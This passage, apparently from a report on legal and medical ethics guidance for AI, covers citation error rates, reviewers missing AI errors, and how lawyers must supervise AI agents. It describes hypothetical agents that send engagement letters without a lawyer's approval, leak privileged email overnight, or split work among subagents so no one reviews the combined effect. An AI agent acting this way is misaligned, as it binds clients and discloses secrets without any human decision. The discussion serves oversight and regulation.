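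Suppose a reviewer checks every citation and catches 90% of the false ones. The chance that any given citation is false and stays in the brief falls to 0.1%, and the chance that the brief contains at least one false citation falls to about 4%. In general, if *e* is the tool's error rate, *m* the share of errors the reviewer misses and *n* the number of citations, the chance of at least one false citation is 1 − (1 − *em*)^*n*. Halving the tool's error rate therefore lowers this chance by the same amount as halving the share of errors the reviewer misses.

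The calculation assumes independence, meaning that one false citation does not make another more likely, and missing one does not make the reviewer more likely to miss the next. In practice errors tend to cluster, since a question on an obscure point of law may produce several false citations at once. Clustering leaves the average at 0.4 false citations per brief before review, but fewer briefs contain any, and the affected briefs contain more of them on average.

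In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) evaluated eight research systems that retrieve legal texts and use them to answer questions, in this case on European data protection law and a national civil code. In the best system, which used GPT-5, only 1.2% to 1.5% of the statements lacked support or contradicted the reference answer, but 8% to 20% of the answers contained at least one such statement. On data protection, 30 of its 149 answers were flawed in this way, and half of those had more than one bad statement. If the same number of bad statements had been spread randomly across the answers, only about one in six flawed answers would have had more than one. Longer answers have more room for mistakes, which explains some of the difference.

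Reviewers' failures cluster too. A lawyer who checks nine briefs perfectly and never opens the tenth also catches about 90% of false citations, but the missed ones are all in the same brief. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, where a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output.

### Error rates of legal AI tools

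In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight models, each of which had been the default in the free version of ChatGPT at some point between late 2023 and late 2025. They checked the more than 8,000 citations the models produced, and counted a citation as false if the case did not exist or if its name and reference number belonged to different cases. GPT-3.5 models had error rates of around 25%. The best GPT-4o model, from mid-2024, came close to 1%, with a rate of 1.23%, but the newer GPT-5.1 had a rate of 6.57%.

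The newer models also cited more cases per document than GPT-3.5, including more obscure ones, which take longer to check. These were general chatbots rather than legal research products, and OpenAI has since released newer models. Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that each new model will invent fewer cases than the last, as a lawyer relying on past experience would have to.

The best recent figures on commercial legal products come from a difficult task. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested tools that survey the laws of all fifty states, using 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI 64%. Answering yes every time would have scored 50%. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes 596 times, whereas Lexis+ AI tended to miss provisions, finding only 29% of those in the reference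 answers. A lawyer could discover many of Westlaw's mistakes by reading the statutes it cited, but nothing in a Lexis+ AI answer would have pointed her to the states it missed.

Both scores may be too low. The reference answers came from a survey by lawyers at the US Department of Labor, who had missed some provisions. Correcting for this raised the score of the researchers' own tool, STARA, from 83% to 92%, but they did not make the same correction for the commercial products. They also had to shorten the background information in their questions to fit Westlaw's 300-character limit. Fifty-state surveys are also harder than most legal research. An earlier Stanford study, which the ABA committee cited in Opinion 512, tested leading research products on a wider range of questions and found errors or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those results are now mainly of historical value.

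Counting invented cases also misses a common kind of error. As *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues, a real case may not support the statement that cites it. It may come from the wrong state, or a later decision may have overruled it. A tool could therefore rarely invent cases and still often misstate the law.

Software can do some of the checking. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had AI agents search for them. An agent using GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but about six in ten of its warnings were false alarms. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, running the company's Opus 4.8 model, found only 62.8% of the errors, but only about one in four of its warnings were false alarms. Wrong page references were the hardest to detect, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. The agents also found more than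 ten citation typos that the briefs' human authors had made years earlier. An agent like this is useful as an additional check, but a lawyer who relied on it alone would miss many errors.

### Whether professionals catch AI errors

Williams found no studies of how often lawyers catch AI errors, so most of the evidence comes from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

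The product was imaginary, so these percentages do not describe what happens in a hospital. But the experiment closely resembles the situation in which Opinion 512 allows less checking, where a professional sees a tool get a small set of cases right and then relies on it.

Training may not be enough to stop professionals from relying on faulty AI output. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions containing deliberate, clinically significant errors. The physicians who received the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial can't show how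 much it helped, but it did not fully protect them from the errors.

In another study, physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, a task closer to a lawyer approving an agent's outgoing email. Some of the drafts contained errors, and physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous ones on average, according to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

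*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice made participants less accurate than they were with no advice. The review also reports that people defer to AI more when its answers are harder to check, and that adding an explanation sometimes makes them trust a wrong answer more.

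Citations are easier to check than diagnoses because a lawyer can look up a case, while a physician reading a mammogram cannot look up the right answer. A lawyer who opens every cited case should therefore catch nearly all the invented ones, and the greater danger is that the lawyer never looks. The medical results are a better guide to how lawyers might handle a plausible misreading of a real case.

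John and colleagues surveyed 380 Indian law students about checking AI output. Students who had come across fabricated citations several times rated their own checking at 4.2 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.8 for those who had never seen one. The researchers suggest that students learn to check after a bad experience. But students who check more may also find more fabrications, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

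The table below applies the 40-citation calculation to the rates Liu and colleagues measured. The last column uses the physicians' performance with patient messages as an example of poor review, although lawyers checking citations should do better.

| Chance that each citation is false | False citation in brief, no review | Reviewer catches 90% | Reviewer catches one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (example above) | 33% | 4% | 23% |
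| 1.23% (best GPT-4o model) | 39% | 5% | 28% |
| 6.57% (GPT-5.1) | 93% | 23% | 83% |

At GPT-5.1's error rate, even a reviewer who catches 90% of false citations would miss at least one in almost a quarter of briefs. A lawyer using the model would have to look up every citation, which might take most of the time the tool had saved. Williams calls this the "verification-value paradox".

### Whether competence could require AI

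Comment 8 refers to the benefits of technology as well as its risks, so a lawyer might one day breach Rule 1.1 by refusing to use AI. Williams notes that in 2024 a New York State Bar Association task force raised the possibility of a duty to use it. An article in the State Bar of Michigan's journal argues that lawyers who neglect to become competent with generative AI could breach their duties, because their clients might receive slower and poorer service. The article warns that relying on AI too much could also breach those duties.

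New York's version of the comment covers only "technology the lawyer uses", so a lawyer who avoids AI has little to keep up with. The ABA's phrase, "relevant technology", is broader, but keeping up with a technology doesn't mean having to adopt it.

Some companies' in-house lawyers already say they will hire only law firms that use AI. Writing in Techdirt, Gellis doubts that this is consistent with the in-house lawyers' own duties. Whether AI helps depends on the task and the tool, and a tool that exposed the company's secrets would harm the company.

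It is also uncertain whether professionals do better work with AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) describes a randomised trial with 50 physicians, some of whom could use a language model as well as their usual resources. As *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports, the median diagnostic score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Yet the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians gained little from access to the model, perhaps because they did not know when to follow it. The trial used a model from before late 2024, and the result might differ today. Still, a duty to use AI would not by itself guarantee clients better service.

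The case for a duty to use AI tools is strongest for narrow tasks where software finds things that people miss and a lawyer can easily confirm them. A team of lawyers spends more than six months on the Department of Labor's survey, yet STARA found provisions on self-employment assistance in five states that the team had overlooked. A client who pays for a fifty-state survey could fairly ask why the lawyer did not run such a tool as a second check. The same would apply to software that looks for false citations, once it gives fewer false alarms.

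The Washington committee points out that lawyers already have to use some technology, because court rules can require electronic filing, but it does not extend that requirement to AI. A requirement to use AI may well appear first in a malpractice suit, if an expert witness testifies that careful lawyers now routinely run an AI check that the defendant skipped.

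## Supervising AI agents under rules written for human assistants

Amanda, the associate in the Washington committee's example, gave a partner a motion she had drafted with an untested AI tool. Rule 1.1 covers Amanda's conduct, and Model Rule 5.1, on lawyers who manage or supervise other lawyers, covers the partner's. Model Rule 5.3 covers nonlawyer assistance, meaning help from people or services without a law licence.

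Neither rule mentions AI, and bar committees have applied them to AI agents in different ways. Oregon's committee starts with the company that sells the agent, Florida's compares AI to a human assistant, and California's treats supervising an agent as part of the lawyer's own competence. The approach affects when a lawyer is at fault for an agent's mistake.

### What the two rules require

Under both Rules 5.1 and 5.3, partners and other managers must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their firm has measures, such as policies and training, that give reasonable assurance of proper conduct. A lawyer who directly supervises someone must also make reasonable efforts to ensure that this person behaves properly. The conduct rules do not bind nonlawyers, so for them the test is whether their conduct is "compatible with the professional obligations of the lawyer".

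Paragraph (c) of each rule makes a lawyer responsible for someone else's misconduct only if she ordered it, approved it knowing what had happened, or, as a manager or direct supervisor, learned of it in time to avoid or reduce the harm and failed to take reasonable action. The Minnesota director relied on this paragraph in the case about the deposition transcript.

A lawyer does not break Rule 5.3 just because her paralegal secretly forges a client's signature. A disciplinary office would have to show that she supervised the paralegal poorly, or that she found out in time and did nothing.

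Under Rule 5.2, junior lawyers are responsible for their own conduct even when they follow a supervisor's orders, unless the supervisor reasonably resolved an arguable question. The State Bar of California guidance applies this to AI. Junior lawyers must judge for themselves whether using an agent as a supervisor directs would breach their own obligations, and must not use it that way if it would. If a partner told an associate to let an agent file motions that no lawyer had read, the associate would have to refuse.

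### From paralegals to outside services

Rule 5.3's original comment listed secretaries, investigators, law students and paraprofessionals as examples of assistants. By 2008 many firms were also sending document review and research to outside companies, some of them abroad. The ABA's ethics committee said in Formal Opinion 08-451 that lawyers could outsource legal and nonlegal work if they remained responsible for serving the client competently and met their duties under Rules 5.1 and 5.3.

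A lawyer cannot watch someone working on another continent, so much of the committee's advice concerned steps to take before the work began, such as checking references, asking about the provider's security and hiring, and sometimes visiting its premises. The committee also expected lawyers to get the client's informed consent before sharing confidential information with people over whom the firm had little control.

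*Who supervises the system?* (Meyers and Adler, 2026) recounts that in 2012 the ABA changed the title of Rule 5.3 from "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistants" to "Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance". A new comment gave examples of outside help, including a company that builds a document database and an internet service that stores client information. How much a lawyer must do depends partly on the provider's experience and reputation, the nature of the service, and the terms that protect client information.

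The comment already treats some automated services as nonlawyer assistance, since it includes online storage, which is mostly software. But the rule's text, which prevails over the comment, refers to "a nonlawyer" and "the person's conduct".

ABA Formal Opinion 506, issued in June 2023, covers human staff who handle client intake, the process of taking on new clients. It allows trained and supervised nonlawyers to collect initial facts, run a first check for conflicts of interest, answer general questions about the fee agreement, and obtain the prospective client's signature on it. The prospective client must always be able to discuss the agreement with the lawyer. The lawyer must also handle any question about which legal services the person needs, any fee negotiation, and any request to interpret the agreement.

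A year later, the opening paragraph of ABA Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2024), listed a duty for lawyers "to supervise their employees and agents". "Agents" here has its older legal meaning of people or companies that act on someone's behalf. On supervision, the committee concentrates on firm policies, staff training and vetting vendors. It leaves open how Rule 5.3 applies to software that acts by itself.

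### Supervising the vendor

The Oregon State Bar committee's February 2026 opinion on client intake treats a chatbot vendor like any other outsourcing company. Lawyers must ensure that the vendor performs competently and protects confidentiality. Doing so may include checking references and credentials, understanding the vendor's security policies, learning about its hiring practices, and using confidentiality agreements. The list closely follows one in Opinion 512, which drew on the earlier outsourcing opinions.

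Some of these checks work poorly for agents. A vendor's hiring practices matter if its employees can read client messages, but they give a lawyer little idea of what the agent will do when she tells it to find clients. The approach also requires a vendor, and there is none when a firm downloads a freely available model and runs an agent on its own computers.

The committee applies Rule 5.3 beyond the vendor, to agents that act without prompting. It cites the lawyer's supervisory responsibilities under the rule as the reason to require approval for an agent's autonomous actions, but does not say which nonlawyer the lawyer would be supervising. It also describes a lawyer as "generally responsible" for a nonlawyer's conduct. That is broader than the Model Rule, under which a lawyer's responsibility for another person's act depends on whether the lawyer ordered, approved or knew of it.

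### Supervision as part of competence

California's committee calls for lawyers to supervise AI agents without treating software as a person. In a footnote to the State Bar of California guidance, it gives "supervise" its ordinary meaning unless the text refers specifically to Rules 5.1, 5.2 or 5.3, and states that "the duty of competence requires a lawyer to supervise technological agents". Rules 5.1 to 5.3 apply instead to the people who use the agents. Managers must set clear policies and train staff on tools that work "with limited or no real-time human direction", and must update both for reasonably foreseeable new uses.

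California's Rule 5.3 still has "Assistants" in its title. An existing comment to the state's Rule 1.1 limits that rule to the lawyer's own competence and refers readers to Rules 5.1 and 5.3 for the supervision of other people. If an agent is a tool, using it badly is therefore a failure of the lawyer's own competence under Rule 1.1.

Grounding the duty in competence also affects when a lawyer can be disciplined. Under California's Rule 1.1, a lawyer must not fail to act competently "intentionally, recklessly, with gross negligence, or repeatedly". A single careless lapse in supervising an agent may not meet that threshold, though it could breach a duty to make reasonable efforts. On this point, the rule is more lenient than the guidance's strict tone suggests. A lawyer who did not violate Rule 1.1 could still be charged under another rule if the agent had misled a court or revealed a client's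 secrets.

### Treating the agent as an assistant

In 2023 the Florida Bar's board of governors asked for an opinion on whether lawyers must supervise generative AI under the standard for nonlawyer assistants, according to *Florida considers guidance for lawyers' use of AI* from CLEAR, an association of professional regulators. In the resulting Opinion 24-1, the bar acknowledged that the state's rule defines a nonlawyer assistant as a person, but found the standards for such assistants useful for AI. It said lawyers should have policies for AI, as they do for staff, and should review its work as they would a paralegal's. The Mississippi Bar similarly compares an AI tool to a junior colleague.

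Comparing an AI agent to a human assistant gives lawyers a familiar way to think about delegation. They already know not to give a new paralegal the hardest task, to explain what they want, and to check the first few results closely. The comparison is less useful for deciding how much to trust an agent. A paralegal who has done a task well for a year will probably do it well next week, but a vendor can replace the model behind an agent overnight. Lawyers also may not be able to rely on an agent's explanation of why it did something as much as on a paralegal's, which usually has some connection with the real reason.

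### When the agent makes a mistake

Suppose an intake agent has always saved its letters as drafts. A vendor update then lets it send them, and it sends one that contains a false statement about the lawyer's past results.

If the duty is to supervise the vendor, a disciplinary office would ask how the lawyer chose the company and whether she had arranged to be told about changes. If the duty is competence, it would ask whether she understood what the agent could do and had reassessed it after updates, as the California guidance requires. Treating the agent like a human assistant is the most lenient approach, because a year of good drafts would seem to justify checking its work less closely.

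A lawyer who let the agent send letters and never looked at them would be at fault under all the approaches. A lawyer who tested the agent, restricted it sensibly and then met a failure that nobody had reason to expect would probably be excused under all of them. The choice of approach matters most for lawyers who did some checking but missed a change.

Applying paragraph (c) of Rule 5.3 directly to an agent would oddly give the best defence to a lawyer who never read the agent's messages, because the paragraph depends largely on what the lawyer knew. She could still be in breach of the separate duty to make reasonable efforts, and a disciplinary office would do better to charge her with that breach.

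According to the Oregon State Bar committee's summary, a 2024 joint opinion of the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bars says that a lawyer who lets an AI program give legal advice may be helping its programmer to practise law without a licence. This view treats the programmer as the one acting, so it identifies a person who could have done something wrong. But the programmer may have written general-purpose software and never have heard of the client.

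### Oregon's intake agent

To illustrate the risk of autonomy, the Oregon committee describes a lawyer who gives an AI system the goal "engage a person to become a client". The system can create several agents without any human input and divide the work among them. One gathers information from the person, another drafts an engagement letter, and a third enters the details in the firm's client management system. Because sending the letter would advance the goal, an agent may send it without notifying or consulting the lawyer.

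An engagement letter sets out the terms on which a lawyer takes a case, so someone who receives one may well believe that she now has a lawyer. The committee cites *In re Weidner*, a 1990 Oregon Supreme Court decision under which a client's reasonable belief can be enough to establish a lawyer-client relationship. The belief must rest on more than a private hope, and a letter from the firm offering to represent her is strong objective evidence, even if the lawyer never saw it.

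The lawyer would then owe this person competence, diligence and communication. If the recipient had been hurt in a road accident and had three weeks left to sue, she might sign the letter, stop looking for a lawyer and miss the deadline. If the firm already represented the other driver, it might have clients on both sides of the claim.

Under Opinion 506, a trained human assistant could have collected the same information and obtained the same signature, provided that the client could speak to the lawyer before signing. A lawyer therefore need not send the letter personally. The problem is that no lawyer had decided to take the case. A human assistant with equally vague instructions would probably have known to ask about that.

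The Oregon committee recommends several safeguards for chatbots that talk to prospective clients:

- The website and the chatbot should carry clear disclaimers.
- An automatic alert should go to a responsible lawyer, who promptly reviews the chatbot's messages.
- The lawyer should be able to monitor and change the chatbot's responses, and should review all its communications so that she can correct misstatements.
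- The lawyer should interview each prospective client before forming a relationship or going ahead with one.
- A lawyer should approve an agent's autonomous actions.

The lawyer who receives the alert must determine whether a lawyer-client relationship has arisen and whether the conversation has triggered any other duties. She must then either proceed with the person's case or tell them she will not represent them. The committee allows her to delegate this review to properly trained staff.

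The interview also serves to check whether a person is fit to choose a lawyer. Oregon's Rule 7.3(a) forbids lawyers to solicit anyone they know, or should know, is in no physical, emotional or mental state to make that choice sensibly. A chatbot might keep questioning someone who is typing late at night after an accident, when a human might notice that the person is in shock.

Only some of these measures would have stopped the letter. An alert sent at 11 p.m. does little good if the lawyer reads it at nine the next morning, after the recipient has signed. A disclaimer that the chat creates no lawyer-client relationship would also carry less weight once the firm had sent a letter offering to create one. Approval before sending would have worked, but the committee only calls it "prudent". The interview would also have worked if the firm had set up the system to hold each letter until a lawyer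 had recorded an interview.

The committee also warns that a chatbot must not mislead people about the lawyer's expertise or past results. It notes that more than one state considers a chatbot potentially misleading if it does not identify itself as a chatbot. These limits are easier to build into a product than a test of whether a person reasonably believes she has a lawyer.

### Acts reserved for humans

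Recent guidance also names acts that lawyers should not leave to agents. The proposed Florida opinion goes furthest. According to Robert, its position is that agents should never take depositions (the questioning of witnesses under oath before a trial), negotiate claims, or do anything else that calls for a lawyer's own judgement. As of 5 December 2026, the first of two votes on the proposal was due in the week of 7 December.

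Part of the proposal already appears in Opinion 24-1, which told Florida lawyers not to delegate the negotiation of claims to generative AI. The opinion based this on the rule that human nonlawyers may not do work that amounts to practising law, however well a lawyer supervises them.

| Act | Guidance | Can an agent do it with a lawyer's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| Sending a document to a court | California | Yes, after the lawyer reviews and approves the document |
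| Communicating with a court or making representations for the lawyer | California | Not autonomously |
| Making substantive legal determinations or giving legal advice | California | Only with meaningful supervision and review |
| Giving legal advice through an intake chatbot | Oregon | The opinion gives no exception |
| Forming a relationship with a new client | Oregon | Only after a lawyer interviews the person |
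| Taking a deposition or negotiating a claim | Florida (proposed) | No |

California's conditions differ from Florida's "never" partly because the acts themselves differ. A lawyer can read a document before it is filed. In a deposition, each question depends on the last answer, so a lawyer who approved every question before the agent asked it would in effect be taking the deposition herself, but more slowly.

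Negotiation is harder to classify. If an agent drafts a counter-offer and the lawyer edits and sends it, the lawyer is negotiating with help. If she tells the agent to settle for anything above $50,000 and it exchanges ten messages with the insurer, the agent is negotiating, even though she set the limit. Many arrangements fall in between, such as when the lawyer approves the figures but not the wording. Florida lawyers would need to know which of these the opinion permits.

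The last part of Florida's list, on acts that call for a lawyer's own judgement, helps even less because the lawyer has to decide which acts those are, which is usually the difficult part. Law360 reports that a New York City Bar committee said AI "cannot substitute for professional legal judgment", and that statement has the same weakness. Depositions and negotiation are useful examples because a firm can write them into a policy without further interpretation.

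Under California's guidance, an AI system must not autonomously file anything, contact the court or "make representations on the lawyer's behalf". An agent that emails a court clerk to ask for a free hearing date is contacting the court, even though the message is routine. "Representations" could also include a message to the opposing lawyer agreeing to a date, but the sentence appears in the part of the guidance on honesty towards courts, which suggests that it covers only statements to a court. The separate limits on sending client information still apply to other messages.

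The New York State Bar Association's guideline on AI agents (9E) follows one on supervising "Nonlawyers, Vendors, and Automated Systems" (9D). Katz (2026) reports in *Guidelines on artificial intelligence issued for lawyers* that the association wants its guidelines as a whole to "ensure that legal decisions are in human hands". The guidelines do not amend New York's conduct rules (Captain Compliance, *New York Bar Tells Lawyers*, 2026).

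### California's draft comments

California may give part of its approach more authority by putting it in comments to the rules. The State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) set out a first version for public comment in March. A revised comment to Rule 5.1 would have managers make reasonable efforts to establish policies on AI use, and a revised comment to Rule 5.3 would have lawyers instruct and supervise their nonlawyer assistants in using technology, including AI. Both comments address people who use AI, which fits the committee's view that an agent is a tool.

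Stephens, who criticised the draft in July, points out that the term "agentic AI" appears nowhere in it, although the state's Supreme Court had specifically asked the bar to consider agents. He thinks the omission was deliberate and a mistake. The committee did address agents in its practical guidance, but that guidance has less authority than a comment would.

He mainly criticized the draft comment to Rule 1.1 that would have lawyers "independently review, verify" any output, but the State Bar of California committee had already replaced it in June, before his article appeared. The new text would require lawyers to exercise professional judgement about "all aspects" of using a technology, including its inputs and outputs. Lawyers would still have to verify that authorities exist and are accurate when they cite them to clients or other parties, and a separate comment covers citations to courts.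 The committee did not change the comments to Rules 5.1 and 5.3.

The June wording removes the strongest argument that a lawyer must retrace every step an agent took. It is also vaguer, because "all aspects" could include the steps between the instruction and the final document, and the comment does not specify how much judgement to apply to each. But a duty to use judgement, unlike the earlier duty to verify everything, lets a lawyer concentrate on the steps that matter.

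The comments are not final. The second consultation closed on 6 August 2026, but the State Bar of California's *Public Comment* page lists the amendments as open again until 12 January 2027. According to Mohebbi and Brewer's report from May, the committee recognises that changes to the rules themselves "may be necessary" as the technology develops.

### Speed and overnight runs

Meyers and Adler, of the large law firm Akerman, argue that the profession built its framework around people and "bounded tools", and that an AI agent is neither. A lawyer who uses one has to supervise "a system of delegated decisions" instead of checking a single answer. Stephens asks what adequate supervision could mean for software that works faster than any human, and who the supervising lawyer is when an agent runs overnight.

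Speed affects some parts of the rules more than others. Under paragraph (c), a supervisor is responsible if she learns of a problem while she can still limit the harm. Suppose a lawyer leaves an agent to prepare documents to send to the other side in a lawsuit, and overnight, while everyone is asleep, it puts a privileged email in a folder that the opposing lawyers can open. She would have had more chances to notice if a human assistant had done the same work over several days.

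The duty to make reasonable efforts still applies, but the lawyer has to do most of the supervising before she leaves the office. She could give the agent a private folder and move the documents herself in the morning. The agent could then work all night without being able to disclose anything to the other side, and she could still reverse its mistakes when she arrived.

Reading everything the next day is a poor substitute, because if the agent took 600 steps overnight, spending thirty seconds on each would take her five hours. She would do better to check every document before it leaves the firm and only a sample of the internal steps. This is close to how a partner supervises a large team of human reviewers, whose individual decisions she never sees.

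In a large firm, Stephens's question about who supervises an overnight run has several possible answers. An associate may have started the agent, a partner may be in charge of the case, an IT manager may have set the permissions, and the firm's managers may have approved the product. The rules can apply to all the lawyers among them. The managers are responsible for the firm's compliance measures, the partner for the associate, and the associate for her own competence. The IT manager is a nonlawyer under Rule 5.3. Each of them may assume that someone else is watching the agent, and a firm can reduce that risk with a policy that names one lawyer to supervise each run.

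He also worries that bars might hold the partner strictly liable for everything the agent does, but Rules 5.1 and 5.3 require only reasonable efforts. A firm would still have trouble showing that it had made reasonable efforts if it let agents run all night with broad permissions because no human could keep up with them.

### Agents that create other agents

Subagents, which another agent creates to do part of its task, are harder to supervise. In the Oregon example, no subagent is assigned to decide whether to accept a client. One collects facts, one writes a letter and one fills in a database, and each task looks harmless alone. A lawyer who reviewed the tasks separately might approve them all and miss their combined effect.

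Human delegation also forms chains, as when a partner supervises an associate who supervises a paralegal, but a lawyer is responsible at each level above the last. In 2008 the ABA committee addressed longer chains by advising lawyers to investigate both the outsourcing company and the individuals who would do the work. Nobody can investigate a subagent this way, because it may not exist until the task begins and may disappear seconds later.

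A lawyer can control what the whole group of agents is able to do more easily than how they divide the work. If none of them can send email, the division matters less. To set such limits, she needs to know whether a limit on the first agent also applies to every agent it creates, and whether an instruction such as "do not contact the client" reaches them all. The Oregon committee describes how subagents arise but does not tell lawyers to ask these questions.

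### An assistant that cannot lose a licence

Meyers and Adler note that an AI agent has "no license to lose". Paralegals do not have a law licence either. Under a comment to Rule 5.3, lawyers should take into account that nonlawyers lack legal training and are not subject to professional discipline. The rule was therefore written for assistants whom the disciplinary office cannot reach, and it makes the lawyer responsible for supervising them.

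But a paralegal has other reasons to be careful. She can lose her job or her reputation, and a state can prosecute her for practising law without a licence. She may also refuse an instruction that seems wrong, or ask the lawyer about it. A firm with human staff has these safeguards without having to arrange them, which is probably part of why supervision under Rule 5.3 has worked as well as it has.

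With an agent, the firm has to provide the equivalent through its choice of product, permissions and checks. It can stop using an agent that makes a serious mistake, just as it can dismiss a careless employee, but the same model may be in use at hundreds of other firms and will go on making the same mistake there unless its provider corrects it. Reporting the fault to the provider may help those firms' clients more than disciplining the lawyer would, but neither Rule 5.1 nor Rule 5.3 requires her to report it.

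## Medical ethics guidance, from telemedicine to AI that prescribes

The Oregon bar worries that an AI agent might take on a client by accident. Physicians faced a similar problem decades earlier, when they began using the telephone and the internet to treat people they had never met. Medical bodies had to decide when such a person became a patient and what the physician then owed them.

Earlier medical ethics guidance applied easily to AI as long as a physician made the final decision. But in 2026 Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions under an agreement that would phase out physician approval of each renewal.

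### The test for telemedicine

In the late 1990s, websites began selling prescription drugs to anyone who filled in an online questionnaire. A physician the buyer had never met, often in another state, approved the orders. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) responded with guidelines on internet practice in 2002 and a model policy on telemedicine in 2014, which it revised in 2022.

Under the 2014 policy, a physician-patient relationship begins when both people agree that the physician will diagnose or treat the patient, whether or not they have met in person. The physician must then meet the same standard of care as in an in-person visit and hold a licence in the state where the patient is. Prescribing based only on an online questionnaire does not meet that standard.

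The AMA added an opinion on telemedicine to its Code of Medical Ethics in 2016. Like ABA Opinion 512, it starts from the premise that technology changes the setting but not the professional's basic duties. A physician who prescribes remotely should confirm who the patient is, decide whether remote care suits that patient's needs, assess whether the drug is appropriate and safe, and document the evaluation. The physician should also make up for what the technology cannot do, for example by having a nurse examine the patient in person.

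The test is therefore whether a relationship exists and whether the care is as good as it would be in person. It doesn't approve or ban any device. A physician can renew a blood-pressure drug by video if the patient has a reliable monitor at home, but should arrange a visit if a reading is needed and the patient can't provide one.

This worked for telemedicine because a physician was always involved. When software decides by itself, a regulator can still compare the result with the ordinary standard of care, but it is unclear who has entered into a relationship with the patient.

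### Patient-data law

Ethics opinions play a smaller role in protecting confidentiality in medicine than in legal practice. Under the AMA's Code, physicians who keep electronic records should choose systems that restrict access, allow audits of who has opened a record, and keep the data secure, including when an outside company stores it. But the detailed, enforceable duties come from the federal Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) and its regulations.

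HIPAA covers most physicians, hospitals and health insurers, as well as their "business associates", the companies that handle patient information for them. Before an AI company transcribes a clinic's consultations, the clinic must sign a contract with it that limits what it may do with the recordings. If the company misuses the recordings or fails to secure them, the federal health department can penalise it directly.

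A legal AI vendor that breaks its promises about client files has usually broken only a contract, whereas a medical vendor may also have broken federal law. The medical vendor therefore shares the duty with the physician, who still has to choose a vendor that will sign the contract.

HIPAA has gaps, however. Patients cannot sue under it, and it generally doesn't apply to a consumer chatbot that someone consults without a physician. It also stops protecting information once a company has properly removed the identifying details, so a vendor whose contract allows it to remove them may be able to train on patients' records. The AMA wants stronger protection, and under its AI policies, reprinted in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), people should be able to keep their data out of generative AI tools, including the data used to train them.

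### Guidance for physicians who use AI

In the AMA's 2026 survey, 81% of American physicians used AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023, according to Healthcare News' *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows*. The average physician had 2.3 uses for it, up from 1.1. The most common were summarising medical research and documenting care, so the 81% figure doesn't measure how many physicians let software make clinical decisions.

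In spring 2024, the FSMB adopted a report on AI in clinical care. The report says that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its suggestions and should be ready to justify her choice, so she can't answer a complaint by blaming the software. It also recommends compulsory continuing education on AI and offers health systems and developers guidance on reducing liability concerns (FSMB, 2024).

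The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, published an ethics position paper in 2026. Psychiatric Times' *Ethics and AI Use in Medical Practice* (2026) summarises the paper's argument that AI cannot be accountable to patients or form a therapeutic alliance with them. The ACP wants physicians to use AI to support their own judgement, and warns that relying on it too much could erode their skills, especially among trainees. Whether to tell a patient about AI use depends on the patient, but "the newness of AI and patient concerns suggest erring on the side of disclosure". This gives physicians more discretion than the New York City Bar's consent rule for AI notetakers gives lawyers.

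In June 2026 the AMA's delegates told the association to seek laws governing AI that acts with little or no human involvement. Such tools would have to "be used at the direction of the treating physician" and have transparent, auditable data demonstrating their safety (Henry, *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*). The delegates also opposed letting AI replace physicians' review of insurance coverage decisions, according to Physicians Practice's *AMA adopts new policies to keep AI under physician oversight* (2026).

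These policies are separate from the opinions in the AMA's Code and set out what the association should lobby for. They therefore constrain an AI system only if a legislature or regulator adopts them.

One existing AMA policy would be easy to implement as a setting on an AI agent. Under it, AI tools may not create records or communications on a physician's behalf without "that physician's consent and final review". An agent that answers patients' messages would therefore need the physician's approval before sending each reply.

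### Responsibility for tools physicians cannot inspect

Like a lawyer, a physician usually can't see how a model was trained or how often it fails in cases like hers. If she works for a hospital, someone else may have chosen the model, though 85% of physicians in the AMA survey wanted to take part in decisions about adopting AI or at least be consulted. The ethics guidance still leaves her responsible for the result. Checking each output is an imperfect safeguard, since physicians in the experiment missed two thirds of the erroneous AI-drafted messages they reviewed.

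The AMA divides the liability. Under the policies that Tyroch reprints, developers of autonomous clinical AI must accept liability for harm caused directly by its failures, and should insure against it. An employer that makes physicians use a tool is liable if the requirement prevents the physicians from reducing a risk. Physicians should not be liable for a tool's performance when they had no reason to know of concerns about its quality or safety. Developers should disclose a product's training data, limitations and test results before a sale, and physicians should think carefully before buying one without these disclosures.

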